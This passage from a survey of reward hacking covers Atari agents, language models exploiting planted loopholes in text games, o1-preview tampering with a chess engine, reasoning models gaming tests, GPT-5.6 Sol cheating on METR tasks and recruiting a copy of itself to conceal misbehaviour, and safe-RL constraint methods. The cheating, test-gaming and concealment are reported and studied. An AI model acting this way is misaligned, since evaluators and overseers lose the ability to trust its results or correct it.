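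*Go-Explore* is unusual because it counts both the runs that used the bug and those that did not. The bug appeared in the best route of 51 of 100 runs, or 89% of the 57 runs that completed the first level. This is strong evidence about one search method in one game. It is little guide to how often a trained policy would use the bug, because the researchers removed it before they trained one.

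## Do more capable agents do it less?

Greater capability could make exploits less common or more common. An agent that gets itself killed on level 1 of Road Runner does so because it plays level 2 badly, so a better player should stop. But a better player also sees more of a game, such as the buggy treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge, and can carry out tricks that a beginner would fumble. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to keep the reward fixed and change only the agent's capability.

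### Larger networks and longer training

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated environments. The agent controls cars on a highway, sets social-distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or plays the Atari game Riverraid, flying a plane over a river and shooting at enemies. The researchers wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards and paired each with a true reward. They trained agents on the proxies and then measured how well the agents did on the true reward.

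Their main way of making agents more capable was to enlarge the neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the environment. The table shows what happened to the true reward as the networks grew:

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
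| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Medical risk replaces cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

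The researchers chose flawed proxies, so five drops out of nine are little evidence of how common reward hacking is. The comparison between small and large networks is more informative, since both had the same reward. Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops phase transitions because the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour once its network passes a certain size.

In one of the traffic tasks, the designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks merge onto the highway and slow the other cars a little, while agents with large networks stop on the ramp and stay there so that highway traffic never has to slow down.

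Suppose, for example, that 20 cars have to travel 3 kilometres. If the last car merges, all 20 drive at 27 metres per second and arrive after about 111 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds, but the stopped car is still waiting when the simulation ends after 600 seconds. Stopping that car raises the proxy, average speed, from 27 to 28.5 metres per second, but it also lengthens the average commute from 111 to at least 125 seconds.

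The result for diabetes is less clearly a case of reward hacking. The larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, so their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. They count the larger networks as worse because they chose cost as the true reward, but many patients would prefer the safer treatment.

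"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" also varied capability in ways other than network size. In the traffic environment, giving an agent finer control over its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID-19 environment, more frequent testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly.

Riverraid, the only video game of the four, gave mixed results. One proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks did better on both, even though destroying enemies earns points, because they steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints.

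Longer training had a different effect. In this test, the true reward favoured staying alive and flying smoothly, and the proxy put too little weight on smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, but the true reward fell as training continued. Larger networks and longer training can each make an agent more capable, but in this game only longer training lowered the true reward.

Some of the agents rewarded for not shooting also found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level. The simulator keeps running, so the agent earns a high reward for surviving peacefully. The bug resembles the pause in Tetris, except that the agent keeps earning reward while it waits.

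Checking beforehand that a proxy reward rises and falls with the true reward may not reveal that agents will hack it. Pan and colleagues compared the two rewards over 30 episodes, once with agents that had completed less than 1% of their training and once with agents at their highest proxy reward. In most cases the two rewards were strongly correlated, but agents still hacked the proxy. The correlation was weaker for the trained agents. The check covers only the situations an agent reaches, and an agent early in training may never reach the situation where the two rewards diverge.

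The researchers also tried to detect harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that people had approved. Each detector they describe scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%, so these methods could miss the change.

### How skill can remove one exploit and reveal another

Greater skill can make reward hacking either less or more likely within a single game. Suppose an agent with skill *s*, between 0 and 1, has three options. It can circle over an easy target, which always earns 20 points. It can try to finish a race, which earns 50 points and succeeds with probability *s*. Or it can attempt a trick that earns 60 points but requires three difficult manoeuvres in a row, each of which succeeds with probability *s*. On average, the race is worth 50*s* points and the trick is worth 60*s*³.

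| Skill | Circle | Race | Trick | Best option | Races finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | Circle | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 25 | 7.5 | Race | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 40 | 30.7 | Race | 80% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 45 | 43.7 | Race | 90% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 47.5 | 51.4 | Trick | 0% |

As skill rises to 0.9, the agent stops circling and finishes more races, so improvement appears to have solved the problem. Above about 0.91, the trick becomes worth more than the race, and the share of finished races drops from about 91% to zero. A designer who had tested only the first four agents would have had no warning, because the reward was the same throughout and the score never fell.

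A more skilled agent should stop looping in Bank Heist, where good play earns more points, but not in CoastRunners, where circling earns more. Pan and colleagues mostly found exploits like the one in CoastRunners because they had designed proxies that could diverge from the true reward, so their results can't show how often better play removes an exploit.

### A larger count with weaker labels

A survey of many environments could help show whether more capable agents hack rewards less. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, analysed 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The environments include the Atari games Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Pac-Man and Asteroids.

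The researchers built six automatic detectors for different kinds of reward hacking. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and largely agreed. On those episodes, 78.4% of the detectors' flags were correct, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking. No expert labelled the other 13,091 episodes. The researchers counted one of these as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular, since the analysis relies on labels from the detectors themselves.

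The sample also seems thin. The researchers report using ten random seeds per configuration. If every algorithm ran in every environment, there were 750 training runs, with only about 20 episodes each. A standard Atari training run of 200 million frames contains more than 1,800 episodes, even if every game lasts 30 minutes. Three of the 15 environments were also custom-built to provoke reward hacking, which makes an overall rate hard to interpret.

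The detectors would skew a comparison between weak and strong agents. One flags scores far above the usual range, and another flags unusual sequences of actions. An agent that excels at Breakout could trigger both, and would then need only one more alarm to count as a hacker. Hacking would appear to rise with skill even if the stronger agents had just learned to play well.

In their controlled experiments, Shihab and colleagues varied the reward rather than the agent's ability. They found that agents hacked at different rates depending on how often rewards arrived and how closely the rewards matched the true objective. These results are useful for designing rewards, but they don't show what a stronger agent would do with the same reward.

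### Language models that play from a prompt

Many game-playing agents are now language models. A program sends the model a description or picture of the game, often with a goal and the model's earlier notes. The model writes out its reasoning and selects an action. Usually nobody has trained it on that game's score, and its network does not change while it plays. The model may note down a trick that works, but no learning algorithm makes it more likely to use that trick in the next game.

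The Road Runner agent dies for points because dying raised its return during training. A language model that lets its characters faint does so as part of a plan, which it may have based on game guides in its training text or on a misunderstanding of the situation. It may also be following a habit from earlier reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as programming.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project in which the model Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Pokémon game. The player travels with a team of creatures that fight battles. If the whole team faints, the player loses half their money and is moved to a Pokémon Center, where the team can recover. Gemini sometimes tried to make its team faint on purpose to leave a place, instead of looking for the way out.

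Better navigation removes the reason for letting the team faint on purpose. Suppose a lost player has a 5% chance of finding the exit in every 20 actions. It will need 400 actions on average. Letting the team faint might take 60, which saves 340 actions but loses half the player's money. A player that knows the way and can walk out in 40 actions would lose both time and money by fainting.

The plan also depends on where the player reappears. Google's report describes this as the nearest Pokémon Center, but *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the rule for Pokémon Red as the last Pokémon Center visited. Under that rule, a player trying to cross a cave may end up back on the side where it entered, with less money.

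Google attributes the strategy to context poisoning, in which false information gets into the text the model works from and keeps influencing its decisions. The same problem led Gemini to spend many hours looking for tea to give a guard, an item that exists in later remakes of the game but not in the original. Spectators report that Anthropic's model, Claude, similarly concluded that it had to make its team faint repeatedly to escape the cave Mt. Moon. This anecdote is weaker evidence than Google's account.

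In both stories, the model seems to have been confused about how to make progress. No score rewarded it for fainting, so "reward hacking" is a poor description of what it did. Some of the language models in the gridworld boat race may also have been confused rather than reward hacking.

### Loopholes planted in text games

Researchers can more easily tell exploitation from confusion when they know exactly what the loophole is. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. They gave the model access to files alongside each game. In some games, a file contained the solution. In others, the files revealed a bug in the game's code, such as one that made Wordle accept short words and fill in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's instructions or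 add text to what the opponent saw.

A program recorded every use of a loophole, so nobody had to judge the model's behaviour afterwards. Each of 12 models played sessions of three games in a row and kept its memory of earlier games in the session. The hack rate is the share of sessions in which the model used at least one loophole. The table shows seven of the models, with their average win rates in games that they played without hacking:

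| Model | Hack rate | Win rate without hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 50.7% |

The weakest player, Gemma, and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had almost the same hack rate. Across all 12 models, the correlation between hack rate and win rate was about 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without Gemma, it dropped to about 0.08. These results give little support to either expectation about skill.

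The win rate is an imperfect measure of skill here because it excludes the games in which a model hacked. If those were mostly hard games, the remaining games are easier, and the win rate overstates the skill of a model that hacks often.

A more controlled comparison kept the models the same and varied the difficulty of the games. Roth and colleagues allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and shuffled a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. For most of the five models they tested, the hack rate rose steadily as the games got harder. This supports the expectation that better players exploit games less, because they find the same game easier and have less need of a loophole. But developers also tend to give stronger models harder tasks, so the advantage may disappear.

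Models hacked less when the researchers told them to follow the rules, and less still when explicitly forbidden to hack, but the rate did not fall to zero. Raising the stakes had little effect, and Claude and Gemini even hacked less when the prompt put them under more pressure to win. Changing the prompt can therefore change a language model's behaviour immediately, whereas designers usually have to retrain a DQN agent.

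Models also tended to repeat a hack once they had used it. In sessions of ten Wordle games, three models often played several games before they first opened the solution file. After that, they almost always used it again. Their networks did not change, so they probably repeated the hack because the earlier success was still in their memory of the session. Reinforcement learning similarly makes an agent repeat a trick that earns reward, but the effect seen here may not last beyond the session.

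A recorded hack is not always deliberate. Roth and colleagues note that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. Their altered Tower of Hanoi accepts a larger disk on top of a smaller one, so a weak player that forgets the rule could be counted as a hacker. Each model's rate also comes from only 25 sessions, five in each of the five games that have a bug, so a single session changes it by 4 percentage points. However, some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, which is hard to explain as an accident.

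### Chess against an opponent that no model can beat

If a task is too hard for all the models, even the more capable ones can't succeed without cheating. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, asked seven language models to beat Stockfish at chess, a program far better than any human or any of the models. The models could write down their thoughts before each move. TIME reported in February 2025 that some of them tampered with the game instead of playing it.

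The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model in January and February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. In one trial, it noted that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers gave them hints.

If only winning counts, a perfect optimiser would cheat here too, because a model that plays honestly will almost certainly lose. It would still almost certainly lose if it got moderately better at chess, whereas getting moderately better at tampering could let it win. If winning is the only goal, then, one would expect more capable models to cheat more.

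Comparisons between models only partly support the idea that more capable agents cheat more. The two models that cheated without hints were among the first language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. But o1, which is more powerful than o1-preview and came out months later, did not cheat, and neither did the newer o3-mini. According to TIME, the Palisade researchers suspected that OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. Early tests of o1-preview had shown even higher rates of cheating, which later fell, and the researchers left these tests out of the final results.

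According to TIME, it is unclear whether the newer models had become less inclined to cheat in general or OpenAI had only blocked this kind of behaviour. The rates are also approximate, since companies can change a model without telling its users. Heavy demand made R1's service unreliable and left it less time to think, which may have worsened its performance.

### What reasoning training changes

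Models from different companies differ in many aspects of training as well as in ability, so comparing them makes the effect of ability hard to isolate. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) reduced this problem in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* by comparing four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first to reason, mainly with reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and programming.

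Each of the eight tests offers a way to score well without doing the intended task, though none is a video game. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. According to the prompt, the evaluation checks only the answer's format, so the model can gain credit by inventing a summary for the empty file. In another, a programming problem includes a test with a wrong expected answer, and the model can pass only by writing code that gives the same wrong answer.

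In all four pairs, the model with reasoning training exploited the tests 32% to 170% more often. A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The smallest increase was in a pair where the model without this training had already learned from examples of written reasoning. Rates rose by an average of 301% on programming tests and 43% on the others.

Part of the increase probably comes from ability alone, since some models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tests to exploit them before the training. But the large difference between programming and other tests suggests that models also carried over habits from the training, which included many programming problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues consider both explanations plausible but did not measure how much each contributed.

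Letting the same model reason for longer is a cleaner test, because it can improve performance without further training. All six models compared exploited the tests more often with high reasoning effort than with low. However, the error ranges overlapped for three of them, and more reasoning reduced every model's rate in at least one test. In a test about sales quotas, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, whereas o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. Extra reasoning can help a model find a loophole, but it can also help the model recognise that nobody wants it to use one.

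The evidence does not support a general rise or fall in reward hacking with capability. Models exploit easy games less than hard ones, which fits the idea that skilled models don't need loopholes. But reinforcement learning, one of the main ways developers have made models more capable, raised the rate of exploitation in all four pairs. In the chess results, a newer and stronger model cheated less, possibly because its developers worked to prevent cheating. A model's training may therefore matter more than its capability.

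### When cheating changes the measure of capability

Comparing cheating between more and less capable agents requires a measure of capability that does not depend on cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

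METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
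|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, although it may never have tried. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, so the estimate rests on too few of the tasks that matter most. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

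The way cheating is scored affects any plot of cheating against capability. A model that cheats often may look weaker than it is if cheating counts as failure, but extremely capable if it counts as success. A researcher could therefore make cheating appear to fall or rise with capability just by changing the scoring rule. Atari scores have the same problem. The Q\*bert agent that made the platforms blink looks like a brilliant player if you see only its average score.

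The rate of cheating is uncertain too, because researchers can count only what they detect. Suppose a weaker model cheats in 20% of its runs and researchers catch 90% of those. They will report 18%. If a stronger model cheats in 30% of its runs but hides it well enough that they catch only half, they will report 15%, and the stronger model will appear to cheat less.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If future models showed much less cheating, METR could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says an ordinary test before release cannot determine whether a model has stopped misbehaving or learned to hide it, because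 that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

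## What happens when the objective is given an explicit term for safety?

OpenAI's boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats while it circled for points in CoastRunners. OpenAI does not say whether fires and crashes lower the score, but the boat still scored more than it could have by racing normally, so they cannot have lowered its score much. If they did not affect the score, the boat had no reason to avoid or seek them.

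Suppose one route earns 100 points without a crash and another earns 101 points with 50 crashes. An agent that maximises the score takes the second route for one extra point. If the safe route earned 102 points, the agent would take it and look careful, although its objective would be the same.

An experiment with Pong shows this indifference more clearly than the boat does. Saunders and colleagues declared the area near the bottom of the screen forbidden, though the paddle can go there without loss in ordinary Pong. An agent trained on the usual score entered it more than 10,000 times. The obvious remedy is to include the harm in the objective.

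### Penalties and constraints

Designers usually do this in one of two ways. Write R for the task reward in an episode and C for the amount of harm, such as the number of crashes. With a penalty, the agent maximises the average of

R − λC

where the weight λ is the number of points that one crash costs. With a constraint, the agent maximises the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below a limit d.

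In the following example, a boat can circle fast, circle carefully, finish the race or stay at the start. The last three columns show R − λC for three values of the weight λ.

| Policy | Points | Crashes | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle fast | 100 | 12 | 88 | −20 | −380 |
| Circle carefully | 60 | 2 | 58 | 40 | −20 |
| Finish the race | 50 | 2 | 48 | 30 | −30 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

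At λ = 1, the weight on the safety term is too low and the boat keeps crashing. At λ = 10, the boat slows down. At λ = 40, the penalty for just two crashes exceeds the points the boat can earn, so it does nothing. Any λ between 4 and 30 has the intended effect on crashes.

The boat won't finish the race however heavily the safety term is weighted, because careful circling earns more points than finishing, with the same number of crashes. A safety term can make an agent pursue the wrong task more carefully, but someone still has to correct the task reward.

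The range of suitable weights also depends on skill. Suppose the best a beginner can manage is 20 points with 10 crashes. It does better by moving than by staying still only if λ is below 2, while a skilled boat slows down only if λ is above 4. No fixed weight suits both, and a weight chosen for the skilled boat may keep the beginner at the start, so that it never becomes skilled. Step penalties that encourage an early death can trap a beginner in a similar way. One solution is to start with a low weight and raise it during training, as Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) did in *SafeLife 1.0*.

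A constraint lets the designer state the requirement directly. With a limit of two crashes, the boat circles carefully, and nobody has to decide what a crash is worth in points. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give this as a reason to prefer constraints, since designers cannot work out the correct penalty weight from a safety requirement before training. They add that a fixed weight that produces a safe final policy does not guarantee safety during training.

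However, the usual constraint limits the average number of crashes per episode. With a limit of seven, the boat could circle fast in half its episodes and carefully in the other half, averaging 80 points and seven crashes. It would meet the constraint even though it crashed 12 times in each fast episode.

Many methods, called Lagrangian methods, enforce a limit on harm by automatically adjusting the weight of a penalty. The weight rises when harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it. Suppose the limit is two crashes, and the weight starts at 0 and changes by 0.5 for each crash above or below the limit. If the boat circles fast and crashes 12 times, the weight rises to 5. If it then circles carefully and crashes twice, the weight stays at 5.

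With a limit of seven, the same rule never settles on a weight. The weight rises from 0 to 2.5 and then to 5. At 5, the boat slows down and has five fewer crashes than the limit allows, so the weight falls back to 2.5, the boat speeds up again, and the cycle repeats. Real methods swing less sharply because they adjust the policy gradually, but Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a training run with large swings can have the same average harm as a steady one.

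### A penalty larger than any possible gain

If the weight on safety might be too low, a designer could choose a very large one. Saunders and colleagues tried this in Pong, where the agent was forbidden to enter the area near the bottom of the screen, and in Road Runner, where it was forbidden to lose a life on level 1. Each penalty exceeded the best return their agents achieved without intervention, by 46 in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner. No later gain could make up for such a penalty, so a perfect optimiser would never break the rule to earn more points.

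The penalty greatly reduced the number of forbidden outcomes but did not eliminate them, and their rate did not appear to be falling to zero in either game. In Road Runner, the agent also occasionally got stuck with a policy of dying quickly, which gave it huge negative rewards. These deaths were a failure of learning rather than a flaw in the objective, since dying no longer increased the agent's reward.

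The researchers used Pong to look for the cause. They suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it continues to train. Because a network stores all its skills in the same parameters, updates that improve other parts of the agent's play can gradually undo its avoidance of the bottom of the screen. Once the agent avoids that area, its recent experience no longer includes the penalty, so the penalty has no further effect until the agent goes back and incurs it again.

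Chance was another possible cause. The agent drew its actions at random, according to probabilities set by its network, so it could occasionally pick a forbidden move that it had learned to consider bad. To separate the two explanations, the researchers switched the learning and the randomness on and off. They counted how often the agent attempted to enter the forbidden area, while a blocking system prevented it from getting there:

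| Choice of action | Still learning? | Forbidden attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable | Yes | 0.079 |
| Random | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | No | 0 |

Turning off learning cut attempts at the forbidden move by three quarters when the agent chose at random, and to zero when it did not. Turning off only the randomness increased them, possibly because an agent without randomness makes the same choice whenever it sees the same screen. Once the forbidden move ranks highest, the agent keeps attempting it until the penalty changes the policy.

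The network's probabilities also suggest forgetting. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. At the ordinary rate of 0.012 attempts per episode, the agent would make about 120 attempts in 10,000 episodes, long after it first learned to avoid the area.

A larger penalty would not necessarily help, because it would strengthen each correction without making it come any sooner. Ray and colleagues identify the same limit in standard methods that keep no memory of past play, which must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They suggest methods that store old experience or learn a model of the world. Another option is to filter out harmful actions before they take effect. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate filters can greatly reduce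 violations during training while matching the performance of constrained methods.

The only evidence for forgetting comes from a Pong agent whose forbidden moves the researchers blocked. The agent that received only the penalty probably had the same problem, since it learned in the same way. It is unknown whether forgetting also explains the deaths in Road Runner.

In Space Invaders, the forbidden action was shooting the player's own defensive barriers, and reward clipping prevented a large penalty for it. At γ = 0.99, two extra hits on enemies within the next 68 steps outweigh the clipped penalty, so an agent could increase its discounted return by shooting through its own barriers.

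The agent did not appear to use that tactic, however, so its forbidden shots may have been careless rather than useful. Removing the clipping would allow a larger penalty, but Saunders and colleagues warn that deep reinforcement learning does not always work well when some rewards are extreme outliers. Shrinking all the other rewards to fit under the clip causes a similar problem, because the penalty is still far larger than they are.

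### How well do constraints work?

Ray and colleagues built OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) to compare constrained methods in a suite of simulated rooms, much like simple video games. A robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. Danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins lie in its way. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route. The simulator measures harm separately from the task reward, as 1 for every step that includes an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise.

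Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the researchers set the limit at an average of 25 harmful steps. They tested two common learning methods, PPO and TRPO, with and without an automatically adjusted penalty. They also tested CPO, which builds the constraint into each update of the policy. The table gives averages over 18 combinations of robot, task and difficulty, on a scale where PPO without a safety term scores 1:

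| Method | Task return | Harm above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety term | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no safety term | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO, adjusted penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO, adjusted penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The adjusted penalties almost eliminated the excess harm, but they also reduced the task return by two thirds or more. CPO lost much less reward but went well over the limit. In the tasks with a four-legged robot called Doggo, PPO with an adjusted penalty had a task return of zero. PPO without a safety term learned to walk and complete these tasks, so the constrained agent seems to have stayed within the limit by achieving nothing, like the boat at λ = 40.

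Ray and colleagues ran each method only three times per task and chose its settings by hand, and they warn that the results may not show the best each method could do. The results therefore don't prove that safe walking is impossible or that safety has to reduce performance so much.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has since built similar tests in the commercial video game Doom, with six tasks that each have their own measure of harm. In one, the agent fires rockets at distant enemies and must avoid hitting neutral characters nearby. In another, it must reach the bottom of a cave quickly, and can either take the stairs or jump and be hurt by the fall. The agent sees only the picture on the screen. *HASARD* tested six common methods and concluded that these methods had key shortcomings in balancing performance with safety.

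A larger comparison followed in 2026. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. They ran each combination ten times, for 500 million steps per run. The table shows the share of tasks in which a method stayed within the limit, and how often it earned the highest reward of all the methods while doing so:

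| Method | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Best safe result, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety term | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPO, harm subtracted from reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO, adjusted penalty | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |

Subtracting harm from the reward worked almost everywhere at level 1 but failed in most tasks at level 3. The higher levels have more hazards or stricter rules, so a weight that made caution worthwhile at level 1 may be too low there. The automatically adjusted penalty kept the agent safe in every task at levels 2 and 3, though it rarely earned the highest reward. P3O, which raises its penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit, had the best result most often but was unsafe in more than a quarter of the tasks.

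Some of the apparent loss of reward from adding safety constraints comes from poor tuning. In one task, where a robot pushes a block to a goal, Tomilin and colleagues changed a setting that controls how far PPO can move the policy in one update. The rewards of three safe methods, which had been between 25 and 34, rose to about 81. In another task, a robot collects goals in a room full of hazards. In one illustrated episode, ordinary PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained method went around most of them and reached 31.

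The results were much worse when the robots had to learn from camera images. In five of the eight tasks, no method, including PPO without a safety term, learned anything useful. In the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward than when they learned from direct measurements, and they did not reliably stay within the limit. The researchers call safe learning from images largely unsolved. This matters for video games because agents usually play them from screen images.

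An average limit is also a modest standard, since an agent that causes 250 units of harm in one episode out of ten and none in the rest still meets a limit of 25. *SB-TRPO* (2025) therefore tests methods with the limit set to zero. To qualify for the best score in its comparison, a method needs a positive reward and a safety probability of at least 50%. That is a low threshold for a limit of zero, which suggests that the goal is hard to meet. Even at a limit of 25, some rival methods tested in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) earned higher rewards than the paper's own method but never found a policy that met the constraint.

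### Harms that nobody listed

All these tests include a complete measure of the harm that counts. In the easier version of one Safety Gym task, the robot can hit a vase without it counting as a safety violation, so it could knock the vase over in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. Wainwright and Eckersley object more generally that there are usually more side effects than anyone can list. Ray and colleagues discuss a similar criticism, that constraints merely move the problem, because an error in the definition of harm can be as dangerous as an error in the reward.

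Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn a measure of harm from people and may be able to reuse it for other tasks. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. This is a conjecture that their experiments do not test.

A different reply is to penalise any change that the task does not require, so that the agent can avoid side effects without a list of them. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, which adds goals to Conway's Game of Life, to test such ideas. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and its neighbours determine its next state. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. Small disturbances can therefore spread a long way.

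The agent moves around the grid and adds or removes living cells. It earns 3 points for each cell it creates in a blue target area and 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes. Green patterns are worth no points, but many are fragile and close to where the agent works. To measure side effects, the researchers compare the green cells with how they would have been if the agent had done nothing. They don't use this measure in training, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells in particular instead of avoiding side effects in general.

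Agents trained only on points damaged many of the green patterns. The damage fell by 30% to 50% early in training, as the agents learned to focus on their goals, but further gains in skill and efficiency did not make them safer. One would expect this if the agents were indifferent to the patterns, since a more efficient agent makes fewer pointless movements but still goes through a pattern if that is the quickest way.

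Wainwright and Eckersley then added a simple general penalty. The agent lost λ points for every cell that differed from its state at the start, apart from the cells that were part of its goals. It got the points back if the cell returned to its original state. They also tried the penalty in worlds with spawners, which create new yellow cells at random. The results for removing red cells were as follows, with side effects on a scale where 0 means none:

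| World | Weight λ | Task completed | Effect on green cells | Effect on yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 0 | 76% | 0.27 | none present |
| Still | 1 | 70% | 0.19 | none present |
| Still | 2 | 53% | 0.10 | none present |
| With spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| With spawners | 1 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| With spawners | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

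In the still world, the penalty at λ = 1 reduced the damage to green cells by about 30% with little loss of performance, even though it contained no term specific to green cells. Higher weights reduced the damage further but also made the agent less effective.

With spawners, the same penalty backfired, giving the agent a new reason to cause harm. The yellow cells grow at random, so an effect of about 0.1 on them is normal even if the agent leaves them alone. At λ = 0.5, the effect was 0.91 because the agent was destroying the spawners or their cells to keep the grid as it had been at the start. Suppose a spawner would create 20 cells if left alone. At λ = 0.5, the agent would lose 10 points for those cells, as many as it gets for removing ten red cells, so getting rid of the spawner is worth considerable effort.

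At λ = 1.5, the agent disturbed very little because it hardly acted. The penalty did even worse in a task where the agent only had to find the exit. Without a penalty, the agent succeeded in 64% of attempts. With a penalty weight of just 0.1, it succeeded in 6.7%, and the damage to the green patterns did not fall.

It would be fairer to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the agent, so that natural growth does not count against it. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out that in worlds that change by themselves, the agent has to tell its own effects from changes that would have occurred anyway. Calculating exactly what would have happened requires a full simulation, which an agent would not normally have. Wainwright and Eckersley add that penalizing departures from what would have happened may encourage an agent to undo its own good work, since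 improvements are departures too. If each action is instead compared with doing nothing for one step, an agent driving a car might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice.

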